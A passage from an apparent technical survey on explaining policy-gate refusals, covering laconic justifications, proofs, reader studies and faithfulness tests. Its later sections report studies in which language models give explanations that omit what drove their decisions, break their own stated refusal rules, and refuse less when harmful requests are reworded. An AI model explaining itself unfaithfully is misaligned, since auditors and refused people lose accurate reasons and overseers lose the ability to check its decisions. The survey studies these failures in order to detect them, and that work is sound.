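The second question concerned parts and components. If a wheel is part of a car and a bolt is part of the wheel, the bolt is part of the car. "Component" can mean a narrower relation for which this doesn't hold, even though the word's ordinary meaning suggests that it does. A policy has the same problem if managers can delegate authority to a deputy but the deputy can't delegate it further.

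The functional property means that each thing represents at most one thing, so participants had to see that if A and C represent different things, A and C are themselves different. Similarly, if a policy gives each request one approver, two approvals by different people must belong to different requests. The reverse doesn't hold, because one manager can approve many requests.

Warren and colleagues found that people were more accurate when the conclusion followed than when it didn't. The conclusion followed in all of Horridge's items, so including some where it didn't might have produced more errors. One-step arguments took 26 seconds on average, compared with 44 to 54 seconds for arguments with two to four steps.

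In the later study *Making Sense of Description Logics*, Warren, Mulholland and colleagues confirmed the difficulty with functional properties and found signs that people understand conditions better as a list of alternatives. This suggests writing "not (confidential and external)" as "confidential but internal, or external but not confidential, or neither". Warren then tested new keywords for OWL in *Human reasoning and description logics* and found that they could reduce some of the difficulties. Better wording therefore helps, but readers still have to reason about what the conditions imply.

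### Lay readers and compliance staff

No study since 2020 appears to have tested whether lay readers or compliance staff understand bare justifications, though a few have run similar tests.

*In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, reports four experiments. In one, 101 people recruited online judged which conclusions followed from plain-language statements and filled gaps in proofs. More than half had never worked with propositional logic. Scores over the two tasks ranged from 6 to 23 out of 24, with an average of 16, and results on a short test of general cognitive ability explained 30% of the variation. A letter explaining a decision could therefore be easy for most customers to follow and still baffle a substantial minority. The other three experiments compared ways of presenting proofs, and which one people preferred had no effect on how well they understood.

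In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) surveyed people who had read explanations of an agent's policy decisions. The agent schedules nurses' shifts under 20 policies and incurs a penalty for each violation. To explain a choice, a program identifies the penalties that the opposite choice would have incurred. It might report, for example, that a different shift would have gone against the nurse's stated preference. But the explanations were contrastive, and given the Manchester study, readers' own opinions are weak evidence that they understood.

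Experts who assessed explanations of automated bank decisions were much less satisfied. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what EU data protection law requires, most participants found the explanations hard to understand, incomplete and unsuitable for judging whether a decision was lawful. These explanations weren't justifications either, but the complaint about lawfulness is relevant to justifications. A justification names the rules behind a decision, which should help an expert assess the decision, but the expert may also need to know where a rule comes from and whether it is valid.

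In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people deciding on loan applications had a related complaint. Twelve participants found rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand, but twelve said they were hard to understand because they lacked the "reasoning" behind the rules. Justifications also leave out this reasoning. J2 cites the rule against contractors sending confidential files but not the company's reason for it, and adding more logical detail would not supply that reason.

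Justifications may suit lay readers well in one respect, since they include only the rules that concern the reader's own case. When *EUCA* (2021) showed non-experts the rules behind an AI system's predictions, a few wanted to cut them down in this way.

### What carries over to policy decisions

The readers at Manchester knew OWL, the statements they read were in formal notation with meaningless names, and the research was meant to help people debug ontologies. Auditors and refused customers differ from those readers in ways that don't all make the task harder. Most have no training in OWL, but they will read about invoices and passwords, and for reasons other than debugging.

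Refusals under simple rules should be easier to follow than most of the test items. J1, J2 and J3 contain only facts and if-then rules, with no "only", no nesting and no term that turns out to apply to everything. J2 takes a single step, and J1 needs just two intermediate conclusions. Permissions are likely to be harder. The justifications for Case B rely on d2 and d3, which both use "only if", so the reader has to work out that one missing condition is enough to defeat a rule.

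Horridge's score would need adjusting to find the difficult cases under a policy. It adds 100 points for each rule with a compound condition. Such rules are unusual in many ontologies, but r1, r3 and r5 are all of this kind, as is nearly every other policy rule. A company could keep the scoring method and choose new weights based on its own readers' mistakes.

Familiar words probably help people follow an explanation, but they also make it easier to accept one without checking, as the biologist did. This is a particular risk for auditors. If the reversed telecom rule from the NOMOS tests had blocked a payment request, an auditor who read the justification quickly might have seen "overdue" and "blocked" and found the refusal natural.

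A useful test for auditors would include faulty records, which could contain a reversed rule, a false fact or a conclusion that doesn't follow. Perleth and colleagues did something similar with proofs in English, some of which contained a deliberate error, and didn't count a reader's verdict if the reader blamed the wrong step. Only 17 of the 42 people who began their study finished it and gave usable data, so its method is more informative than its results. Refused customers need a different test, in which they read the explanation and say what they would change before applying again. The company can then run the policy on their answer.

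Designers of these tests should also check that people can't pass them without understanding. In interviews with seven people who had some knowledge of logic, Borgwardt and colleagues found that someone could pass their comprehension test on a proof without looking at the proof, just by following the wording of the questions.

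## Cutting superfluous parts and adding reasoning steps

Horridge's readers struggled with some justifications because a clause irrelevant to the conclusion distracted them, and with others because the reasoning depended on an intermediate conclusion that none of the statements spelled out. A program can cut the irrelevant clause or add the missing step.

### Laconic and precise justifications

J1 needs only the first half of r4, not the part about keeping invoices for seven years. Horridge counts a part of a statement as *superfluous* if the conclusion still follows after we replace that part with something trivial. If we replace the second half of r4 with a condition that everything meets, r4 reduces to the statement that an invoice contains customer data, and J1 still entails the refusal.

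A cut must weaken a statement, so it can't remove a condition that limits a rule. Suppose r3 covered files that contain "credentials or source code". We could drop "or source code", because the shorter rule would block fewer files, but not "and goes to an external recipient", because without that condition the rule would block more files than the company's rule does.

Some parts of a justification are necessary but stronger than they need to be. Suppose a rule blocks external transfers of at least 100 customer records, and the justification for a refusal includes the fact that the file holds at least 4,000. The refusal would still follow if that fact were weakened to "at least 100". A *laconic justification* has no superfluous parts, and each remaining part is as weak as it can be without changing its form. A *precise justification* has the same content, with every part written as a separate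 statement. Horridge and colleagues recommend laconic justifications for understanding a conclusion and precise ones for repairing it, because the precise version shows which parts someone could edit so that the conclusion no longer follows.

To test whether a justification is laconic, a program first splits its statements into the smallest possible pieces. It splits r4 into two rules. For a rule about "credentials or source code", it invents a name such as X and writes three rules: a file with credentials is X, a file with source code is X, and the gate blocks any X that goes to an external recipient. The program then removes each piece in turn, and if the conclusion still follows without one, the justification isn't laconic. It also relaxes each number by one, for example from "at least 4,000" to "at least 3,999", and checks again. In Horridge's experiments, the whole test took 0.33 seconds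 on average.

Finding laconic justifications takes more work, partly because there are infinitely many of them. Adding a condition that is always true to a statement produces a new justification. Practical tools therefore search only among weakened statements that closely resemble the originals.

### How common superfluous parts are

Horridge tested 468,819 justifications from the 72 BioPortal ontologies, and 82.7% had superfluous parts. Only three ontologies had no such justifications. One common cause was a two-way definition used for a conclusion that needed only one direction. For instance, a policy might combine r2 and d3 by stating that a recipient is external exactly when its domain is not approved. The refusals in Case A need only r2, and the permissions in Case B need only d3. After Horridge split such definitions in two, 61.5% of the resulting justifications still had superfluous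 parts.

Finding all the laconic justifications for an entailment took 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 0.67 seconds for all the ordinary ones. These averages exclude three ontologies in which the laconic algorithm did not finish for any entailment within ten minutes. Long, deeply nested statements were the main problem. One definition in a clinical research ontology produced more than 47,000 weakened versions.

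A second algorithm weakens only the statements that already appear in a justification, then searches again until it finds nothing new. It was usually slower, but in the three ontologies where the first algorithm had failed, it succeeded for 1,950 of 2,000 entailments, 133 of 139 and 96 of 99. A policy with one duty per statement should greatly reduce the computation either algorithm needs.

### Masking

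Splitting statements can also reveal reasons that the original wording hid. Suppose the company merges r1 and r3 into one rule, "Block a file that goes to an external recipient if it contains customer data or credentials." Suppose also that a scanner reports f1 and f6 on one line, "The file is an invoice and contains credentials." The policy's decisions stay the same, but Case A now has two justifications instead of three.

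The credentials provide a justification with four statements: the merged rule, r2, f2 and the scanner's line. The reason based on customer data needs those four and r4. It isn't minimal, because the four alone entail the refusal, and no justification mentions that invoices contain customer data.

Horridge calls this *masking* and distinguishes four kinds. The example above is external masking.

| Kind of masking | What happens | Ontologies affected, out of 72 |
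|---|---|---|
| Internal | One justification contains several reasons | 9 |
| External | A further reason uses a statement that is in no justification | 23 |
| Cross | Parts of two justifications combine into a further reason | Not reported |
| Shared core | Several justifications contain the same reason | 53 |

If the scanner had reported "The file contains customer data and credentials", the masking would have been internal, because the same four statements would have given two reasons. A shared core appears when a policy says the same thing more than once. If another chapter stated that an invoice contains customer data and must carry a number, there would be a second justification identical to J1 except that it used this sentence instead of r4. Case A would then have four justifications but still only three reasons.

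The number of ordinary justifications can be far too high or too low as a count of the reasons for a conclusion. Horridge found 5,447 entailments with two ordinary justifications but only one laconic one, and a few with 14 to 18 ordinary justifications and 400 to 500 laconic ones. In the US National Cancer Institute's ontology, the conclusion that an immature gastric teratoma is a gastric teratoma has one justification, a definition with a clause stating this directly. That definition masks three longer reasons, with five, eight and nine statements. If an editor deleted the clause, the conclusion would still follow.

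Masking weakens any claim that a refusal had only one reason. If the sender in the merged example were an employee, J2 would disappear, and the credentials would count as the only reason under the test based on the intersection of all justifications, even though the customer data would still be enough for a refusal. Before making such a claim, a company should split its merged rules and facts and recompute the justifications.

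### When cutting harms an audit

An auditor who looks up the trimmed version of r4, "An invoice contains customer data", finds a longer sentence in the policy and has to decide whether the cut was fair. A weakened number causes similar confusion, because "at least 100 customer records" in the justification appears to conflict with the 4,000 in the log.

A part can also be irrelevant to the refusal but important to the auditor. Suppose r3 included the instruction "block it and notify the security team". The duty to notify is superfluous in J3, but an auditor who never sees it won't ask whether anyone notified the team.

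Crossing out superfluous words avoids most of these problems because the original sentence stays visible. The ontology editor Swoop strikes out any term that occurs only once in the justification and the conclusion together. This heuristic is fast, but it misses a superfluous part whose terms also occur elsewhere. It is also unclear how to use strikeout for a weakened number or for one direction of a definition. Horridge reports that users found strikeout appealing, but he didn't test whether it improved their understanding.

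An audit record should therefore keep each statement in full and mark the parts the conclusion depends on. A letter to the person refused can use the trimmed version.

### From a justification to a proof

J1 lists five statements but doesn't show how they combine. A short proof does:

| Step | From | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f1 and r4 | The file contains customer data. |
| 2 | f2 and r2 | The recipient is external. |
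| 3 | r1 and the conclusions of steps 1 and 2 | The policy blocks the request. |

*Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive Quality Measures* (2021) defines a proof as a network of statements connected by inferences. According to Koopmann, the network must have no loops and end in a single conclusion. Every statement either comes from the original set or follows from its immediate premises. An auditor can check each step separately with a reasoner, and a step whose conclusion looks wrong helps locate a faulty rule. For example, someone who knows that this invoice contains no customer data will stop at step 1 and look at r4.

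Reasoning steps are probably more useful for permissions, which rely on "only if" rules. In a proof from Case B's justification {d1, d2, d3, b2, b4}, b2 and d3 first imply that the recipient is not external. Together with b4 and d2, this implies that no blocking rule applies, and the permission then follows from d1.

### Where the steps come from

Some reasoners work by applying fixed *inference rules*, such as "if every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C". A program can assemble their inferences into a proof. Elk, a widely used reasoner for languages in the EL family, works this way. Many reasoners for more expressive languages don't, so they produce no such inferences to assemble. Simple policy rules like r1 to r5 need only one inference rule, which draws a policy rule's conclusion once all its conditions hold.

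Horridge proposed *justification-oriented proofs*, which use *lemmas* and need no inference rules. A lemma is an intermediate statement that follows from part of a justification and can replace that part. In J1, "the file contains customer data" can replace r4 and f1, which reduces the justification from five statements to four. The program makes a replacement only if it lowers the justification's difficulty score. It then finds a justification for the lemma and simplifies that justification in the same way, until every branch ends in original statements.

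In the puzzling proof that there are no people, readers missed that everything is a movie. This method adds that step as a lemma and supports it with two others, that anything with a violence level is a movie and that anything without one is too. Lemmas generally have to come from a consistent part of the justification, because contradictory statements entail everything and could produce an easy but meaningless lemma.

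The program has to consider many possible lemmas. Horridge tried a basic version on nine ontologies. In eight of them, computing a proof took between 0.14 and 3.7 seconds on average, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for a justification. In the ninth, it took about four minutes. Horridge did not test these proofs on readers.

*Elimination proofs* remove one term at a time. Eliminating "invoice" from J1 turns f1 and r4 into "the file contains customer data". Eliminating "approved domain" turns f2 and r2 into "the recipient is external". Eliminating "customer data" reduces r1 to "if this file goes to an external recipient, block it", and eliminating "external" leaves the refusal. At each stage, the program computes a set of statements that follows from the previous set, still entails the conclusion and no longer contains the eliminated term. It uses justifications to find which earlier statements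 each new one came from. Like lemmas, elimination proofs suit reasoners that don't record their steps.

### What makes a proof good

The same conclusion can have many proofs, so a program needs some measure to choose between them. *The Shape of EL Proofs* (2025) compares several, and four of them are easy to calculate for the proof from J1:

| Measure | What it counts | Proof from J1 |
|---|---|---|
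| Size | Statements in the proof, including repeats | 8 |
| Depth | Steps in the longest chain | 2 |
| Cutwidth | Statements a reader must keep in mind at once, in the best reading order | 3 |
| Bushiness | Average number of statements per level | 2.7 |

The cutwidth shows why the order matters. Someone who reads f1 and r4, draws the first conclusion and then turns to f2 and r2 never has to remember more than three statements, while someone who reads all five premises first has to remember five. A further measure, *step complexity*, uses the difficulty scores for justifications to estimate how hard each inference is for people. Merging steps reduces a proof's size but can make the remaining steps harder.

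Koopmann summarises how hard it is to find the best proof. When the number of possible inferences is polynomial, as it is for Elk, deciding whether there is a proof with at most n steps is NP-complete. Each lemma counts only once here, so a longer proof of one premise may be worthwhile if another premise can share its steps. If a lemma instead counts each time the proof uses it, the problem becomes polynomial, because the program can find the smallest proof of each premise separately and combine them. Minimising depth is also polynomial.

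In more expressive languages, the number of possible inferences can be exponential, and all these problems become harder. Even so, proofs made with Elk's rules from a large collection of ontologies rarely exceeded a size of 20, and programs could usually find the smallest proof without a noticeable delay.

### What readers made of different proofs

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) compared four proof formats in a study of 16 university students who knew some logic. The proofs were either text or trees of formulas, and either long or short. The short versions left out trivial steps and merged others. Each student worked through four medical examples aloud over a video call, one in each format.

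The students rated short proofs as easier than long ones, both as formulas and as text. When they ranked the formats from easiest (1) to hardest (4), the median rank was 1.5 for short formulas, 2 for short text, 2 for long formulas and 3.5 for long text. Fifteen of the 16 ranked long text third or fourth, and many found it repetitive. The one student who ranked it first found the repetition helpful for making connections. Students with more experience of logic did not clearly differ from the others in which formats they found easier.

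These ratings measure only how easy a proof seemed. In their experiments, Alrabbaa and colleagues varied the same features, along with interactivity and the shape of the formulas, and found that preference had no effect on understanding.

*On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) reports a smaller test of *elimination* and rule-based proofs. Ten people who often worked with description logics compared proofs of the same conclusions. Six found an elimination proof easier than a detailed proof, one preferred the detailed proof and three saw no difference. In another comparison, seven found the individual steps of an Elk proof easier than those of an elimination proof. The participants disagreed about whether a long proof with simple steps is easier than a short one with intricate steps.

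These comparisons suggest that a company should start with a short proof and let readers expand any step they don't follow. They don't show that adding steps helps, because none of them included a bare justification.

### Evee and Evonne

Two tools for ontologies already work this way. Evee, a set of plug-ins for the editor Protégé, offers several kinds of proof, along with abduction for conclusions that don't follow. *Evonne* (2022) describes a web application that draws proofs as trees. Users can hide everything above a statement, reveal only the previous step or open the whole branch. When they choose how to generate a proof, they can also list terms they already know.

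One of Evonne's views first shows the entire proof as a single step from the justification to the conclusion. Users can pull individual inferences out of that step from either end and push them back in. For J1, an auditor would first see the five statements and the refusal, and could then check why the recipient counts as external under the policy. A second window shows the surrounding part of the ontology and possible ways to remove an unwanted conclusion.

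### Putting a proof into plain language

Most people who receive a refusal need the proof written in sentences. The simplest way to do this is to use a template for each kind of statement and step. Borgwardt and colleagues used templates such as "From the facts that … and …, it follows that …". Step 1 of the proof from J1 would become "From the facts that the file is an invoice and that every invoice contains customer data, it follows that the file contains customer data." The sentences are stiff, but a person can check each template once and reuse it for every decision.

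A language model can make a justification read more naturally, but it can also change the meaning. Suppose it summarises J1 as "We blocked this file because invoices can't leave the company." The policy forbids sending an invoice to an unapproved domain, but in Case B it permits sending one to an approved domain, which may well belong to another company. Someone who believed the summary would stop sending invoices that the policy allows.

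A company can check such a text by translating it back into formal statements and comparing them with J1. Every statement in the text must follow from J1, to confirm that the model added nothing, and every statement in J1 must follow from the premises given in the text, to confirm that the model dropped nothing. Trimming J1 first helps, because otherwise the text would fail for leaving out the seven-year rule.

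The comparison has to use J1, not the whole case. If the model adds that the sender was a contractor, the addition is true and would pass a check against all eleven statements, but it isn't part of J1. The second direction matters just as much, because "The policy blocks this request" follows from J1 but gives no reason. Each "because" in the text also needs its own check, since a model can list the right facts and connect them wrongly.

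The back-translation can contain errors too, particularly if the same model writes the text and translates it. It is safer to use a different model for the translation and to show people the template version whenever a check fails. The statement labels should stay in the text or beside it, so that a reader who doubts the sentence about customer data can look up r4 directly.

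## Whether a justification shows why the AI system acted

Suppose a language model reviews the request in Case A and refuses it because the file is named "payload.pdf". Security specialists call the harmful part of malware its "payload", so the name looks suspicious, although no rule in the policy mentions file names. The company then gives its rules and facts to a reasoner, which returns J2: the sender is a contractor, the file is confidential, and r5 blocks that combination. All of this is true and the refusal follows from it, but the model would have released the same file if it had been named "march.pdf".

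J2 shows that the policy supports the refusal, but not why the system refused. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation names what produced the decision. J2 is unfaithful here even though it gives a good reason, whereas a faithful explanation could give a bad one, such as the file's name. Nobody can observe a language model's decision-making directly, so researchers estimate faithfulness with indirect tests. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rely on different assumptions, and how to validate them is still an open problem.

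How much a justification reveals about the cause depends on which part of the system made the decision.

### When a policy gate decides

The cause of a decision is easiest to establish when a policy gate makes the decision. The gate in Case A has no rule about file names, so the file's name can't have affected the decision, and neither can anything that happened inside the agent that proposed the transfer. A justification computed from the gate's rules and inputs is therefore about the program that blocked the file.

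A justification has to use exactly the rules and facts that the gate had at the time. Suppose the gate couldn't reach the records database that day and never received the fact that the file was confidential (f4). An auditor who later runs a reasoner on the complete facts may get J2, although the gate can only have relied on r1 or r3. The same can happen if someone has edited the rules since.

A company may still ask a language model to describe the gate's decision in words. A program can check that description against the gate without knowing how the model produced it. Arunkumar's *Content Determination Is the Faithfulness Bottleneck* (2026) introduces a benchmark that compares explanations of a synthetic tool-call gate with the gate's exact minimal sufficient reasons. One of its measures, causal recall, is the share of a reason that the explanation covers, taken for whichever reason it covers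 best. An explanation of Case A that cited only the contractor and the confidential file would have full causal recall.

The model that writes the description needs to see the policy. Arunkumar's later study of refused applicants also tested Gemma-4-31B with the request and the decision but not the rules. The model could then only guess why the request had failed, and the share of its explanations that gave recourse fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% for public housing.

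### When a model decides and a reasoner checks

Companies have a practical reason to let a model decide. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classifies about two-thirds of the requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy as procedural, such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation before a booking. A gate given only the tool call can't check these. The paper's verifier is a second language model that reads the whole conversation. With it, three agents refused all 24 tasks that called for a refusal, in each of four trials. When the researchers hid the conversation from a simpler version of the verifier, none of the 104 runs that required a change, such as a new booking, succeeded.

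A company that relies on such a model can run a reasoner afterwards to check its decisions. In Case A, the reasoner would return J2 whether the model had applied r5 carefully or only reacted to the file name. J2 may still be enough for the company in a dispute about this file.

The cause of a refusal affects how the model handles other files. The model that refuses a file because it is named "payload.pdf" will also refuse an employee's harmless file with that name and release a contractor's confidential file called "march.pdf". An auditor who looks only at refusals with valid justifications will see neither mistake. The check is more informative when it fails, because the policy doesn't support a refusal that has no justification, whatever caused it.

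### When a model gives its own reasons

The model could also write its own explanation, such as "I blocked this file because it is confidential and the sender is a contractor." This matches J2 but would be just as wrong about the cause. A model could learn to write such sentences without using them to decide. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) describes a filter that judges images under changing policies. To create reasons for the filter's training data, the researchers gave a generator the correct verdict, told it not to change that verdict, and had it write a short account of the image, the policy and the decision. In the tests, a program removes any such reasoning and scores only the verdict.

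*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. *ConsisGuard* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for guard models, requiring that their reasons apply the policy correctly and their verdicts follow from those reasons.

A model can write its reasons before its verdict. Kang and colleagues' verifier, for example, lists each requirement as met or not met and then decides. But this order doesn't guarantee that the verdict depends on the list. A company could ensure this dependence by having an ordinary program compute the verdict from the list, for example by blocking any call with an unmet requirement. A justification that cited the unmet requirement would then accurately describe how the system combined the model's judgements, leaving only the cause of each judgement uncertain.

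This may make the system less useful. Kang and colleagues tried a strict version in which any unmet requirement blocked the call and the verifier saw a checklist but not the policy's text. Success on tasks that required a change fell from 44% to 29%, and the share of calls blocked rose from 44% to 60%. The strict rule may account for only part of the loss, because what the verifier saw also changed.

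### When several reasons are each enough

Even for a gate, it can be hard to say why it blocked a file. Case A is an example of *overdetermination*. Several reasons are each enough to block the file, so changing any one fact would leave the refusal in place, and no single fact counts as its cause under the but-for test.

Philosophers and computer scientists have developed theories of *actual causation* partly to deal with such cases. The best known, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, describes a system as a set of equations that show how each part depends on others. In Halpern's later version, a set of facts is a cause if changing all of them could have changed the outcome, possibly with other parts of the system held at their actual values, and if no smaller set meets this condition.

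For a gate that evaluates every rule and blocks if any of them matches, the causes among the facts of Case A are its four minimal repairs, which together include every fact except Tuesday. Hana Chockler and Halpern also proposed a *degree of responsibility*, which is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the fact makes a difference by itself. For example, if the sender were an employee, the refusal would depend on the domain, so k = 1 and the unapproved domain has a responsibility of 1/2. The contractor and the confidential classification also have a responsibility of 1/2. The invoice and the credentials each have 1/3, because two other facts would have to change first.

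These numbers measure a fact's position in the rules, not its importance to the company, so the leaked credentials score lower than the contractor.

The theory is more useful when a gate stops at the first rule that matches. If r5 is at the top of the list, the gate applies it, blocks the file and never evaluates r1 or r3. To find the cause, we keep those two rules inactive, as they were, and change the sender to an employee. With only that change, nothing blocks the file, so the sender's status as a contractor is a cause, and so is the confidential classification. The domain, the invoice and the credentials aren't causes, because the gate never evaluated the rules that use them. If r1 were at the top instead, the causes would be the invoice and the unapproved domain.

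| How the gate works | Causes of the refusal among the facts |
|---|---|
| Evaluates every rule | {f2, f3}, {f2, f4}, {f1, f3, f6}, {f1, f4, f6} |
| Stops at the first match, r5 at the top | {f3}, {f4} |
| Stops at the first match, r1 at the top | {f1}, {f2} |

The order of the blocking rules doesn't affect any decision, so nobody can tell these gates apart by changing requests and observing only the decisions. To find out which reason the gate used, an auditor needs a log of the rule that fired. A program can then leave out the other blocking rules and run the deletion algorithm on what remains. For the gate with r5 at the top, this returns J2.

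This analysis requires equations that describe how the system works. A gate's source code supplies them, but a language model's weights come with no such description.

### Correct decisions with incomplete grounds

Researchers can at least check whether the reasons a model states would support its decision. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *RGDT-Bench* for questions about policies, contracts, administrative regulations and the rules for basketball transactions. Six open models produced 86,784 responses. A language model extracted the claims from each response, and a program compared them with a reference answer. To pass, a response had to use the right rules, judge every required condition correctly, support those judgements with evidence, combine them properly and reach the right decision.

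On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions had incomplete grounds. The share ranged from 24.8% for the best model to 76.7% for the worst. In one example, two responses correctly reject a claim. The first relies on a missed deadline, although the claimant had a valid waiver. The second recognises the waiver and rejects the claim as not covered by the policy. Only the second reason is valid, but a test of final answers would score both responses equally.

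The benchmark's standard is stricter than minimal sufficiency. J2 proves the refusal in Case A without mentioning the recipient or the credentials. If the reference answer also required a judgement on those conditions, J2 alone would count as an incomplete explanation. The share of correct decisions that lacked a sufficient proof is therefore presumably below 40.2%.

Telling the models to cover every condition, rule and piece of evidence reduced the gap by only 2.0 percentage points when they answered in ordinary prose and 1.3 points when they filled in structured fields. Arunkumar got much larger improvements in recourse by asking for every rule behind a refusal, but the policies in that study were short and each fact was already a separate feature. The questions in *RGDT-Bench* also require a model to find the relevant facts and interpret them.

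Zhao and colleagues tested eighteen existing evaluators, fifteen of them language models acting as judges, and found them poor at spotting incomplete explanations. Among correct answers, the best evaluator had an AUROC of 57.26%, where 50% is chance. Llama-3.1-70B accepted 98% of the complete explanations but flagged only 10% of the incomplete ones. A small model that the researchers trained on their own labels reached 69.24%. Experts agreed with the automatic labels on 87% of a sample of responses, so label errors may explain some of the existing evaluators' poor performance, but not all of it, since the trained model scored higher.

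A company therefore can't rely on a second model to notice what an explanation leaves out. Even if the grounds are complete, they are only what the model stated, so researchers have to change the input to learn what influenced it.

### What changes a model's decisions

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares the facts that a model's explanations present as influential with those that change its answers. In one example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

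The same problem appeared in a medical question, where Claude's explanations left out a fact that a doctor might legitimately use. According to *Walk the Talk?*, the patient's mental status on arrival affected Claude's answers about three times as much as any other fact. Claude's explanations always mentioned vital signs but never mental status.

These models are old, but a more recent experiment resembles the case of the suspicious file name. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. Three small open models then chose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%.

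The omission doesn't prove that the expert's opinion had no influence on the explanation, since a model might use that information without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for it in the models' internal activity. In one model, a pattern in that activity predicted the expert's choice almost perfectly, and altering the pattern while the model explained itself changed its output. These results don't establish that the explanation drew on the real cause, because a pattern fitted to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. Most of the effect therefore had nothing to do with which answer the expert had chosen. A fourth model passed one of the tests, but differences in the size of the alterations made that result hard to interpret. For now, examining a model's internal activity isn't an easy way to get a trustworthy explanation.

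Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, studied two tasks closer to business use. In one, a model matched a client with a financial adviser. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt that contained three or four suspicious passages. Each time, the model named the three factors that had influenced it most. The researchers then measured each factor in two ways:

- **Necessity:** how often the output changed when they changed that factor alone.
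- **Sufficiency:** how often the output stayed the same when they kept that factor and hid the others.

Across eight model configurations, four of which were GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning, models often left out a factor that scored higher than one they cited:

| Task | By necessity | By sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an adviser | 57.6% | 58.1% |
| Rating a prompt's risk | 25.8% | 8.9% |

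The adviser task gave models more chances to leave something out, since each client had 18 attributes. Each score also came from only three runs, so chance may explain some of the small differences. The explanations were still informative, since the factor named first usually had a strong influence. More reasoning also reduced GPT-5.4's omissions by sufficiency, which fell from 76% to 40% for advisers and from 25% to 3% for risky prompts as it went from no reasoning to high effort. But in the risk task, the models apparently tended to name the most alarming kind of risk. They cited attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules most often, although openly harmful requests had more influence on the rating.

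Neither measure works for Case A, where no single fact is necessary or sufficient. A model that followed the policy perfectly would score zero on all six facts. Tests of policy decisions therefore have to change or keep facts in groups.

In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) test whether whole explanations are sufficient. They prove that the result can depend on which alternative inputs the tester considers, so they have the model generate inputs that fit its own explanation. By this measure, explanations were generally insufficient, and larger or more accurate models did only slightly better. A minimal sufficient reason covers every possible request, so the tester doesn't have to choose inputs, but computing one requires a policy that a program can run.

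### Stated rules and actual behaviour

An explanation such as "I never help with this" states a rule that a tester can check on other requests. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to state their rules for 45 categories of harmful request, then tested the models on requests from public benchmarks. Mittal used the resulting 47,496 observations to calculate how often each model did what its rule predicted.

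| Model | Consistency with its own rules | Categories with no testable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.245 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.294 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.545 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0.800 | 13 |

In most violations, a model complied with a request after stating that it refused all requests of that type. DeepSeek-V3.1 stated an absolute rule against religious proselytising but never applied it in the tests. The only reasoning model, o4-mini, was the most consistent but often gave no clear rule.

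These scores probably exaggerate the gap for ordinary requests. Most of the harmful requests were reworded versions of 450 originals, and rewording is a known way to get around refusals. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the originals but only 23% of the reworded ones. Mittal also used DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge to sort the rules into types and described it as external to the four models, although it was one of them. All four are now well behind the best models.

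*Do LLMs Follow Their Self-Reported Causal Graphs?* found a similar gap in decisions about university admissions and loan defaults. Models first stated which variables should and shouldn't matter. In fresh prompts, they often made predictions that changed with variables they had called irrelevant or that used information from after the outcome.

### Evidence that self-explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion by testing whether a model's explanation of one answer helps someone predict its answer to a similar case. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. The two cases in most pairs differed in at most two features. In each test, one of 18 models answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted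 its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.

The explanations improved accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, which was 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. They also improved accuracy more than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. The advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of the possible improvement, but it appeared in all five model families, so a model's explanations of its own answers seem to contain information that other models' explanations lack.

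Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would avoid intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

These results are compatible with the less favourable ones, because an explanation can improve predictions on average and still leave out the decisive fact in the case under audit. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average improvement may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. Self-explanations are therefore useful as clues about what to test. For a gate, J2 supports the much stronger prediction that the gate will block every confidential file from a contractor if r5 remains in force and nothing can override it.

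### Testing a model against a justification

A company can use such predictions to test whether a model behaves as the justification implies. In Case A, more than one justification is sufficient for the decision, so the company first has to isolate one. Changing the domain to an approved one eliminates J1 and J3 and leaves only J2. The company then changes one thing at a time and compares the model's response with the result under the policy.

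The table shows the predictions for a file still called "payload.pdf". One imaginary model refuses files with suspicious names and ignores the policy. Another applies the policy but also refuses files with suspicious names.

| Change | Policy | Model that considers only the name | Model that considers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Block | Block | Block |
| Cited fact: the sender is an employee | Permit | Block | Block |
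| Uncited fact: the name is "march.pdf" | Block | Permit | Block |
| Rule: r5 is gone | Permit | Block | Block |
| Both facts at once | Permit | Permit | Permit |

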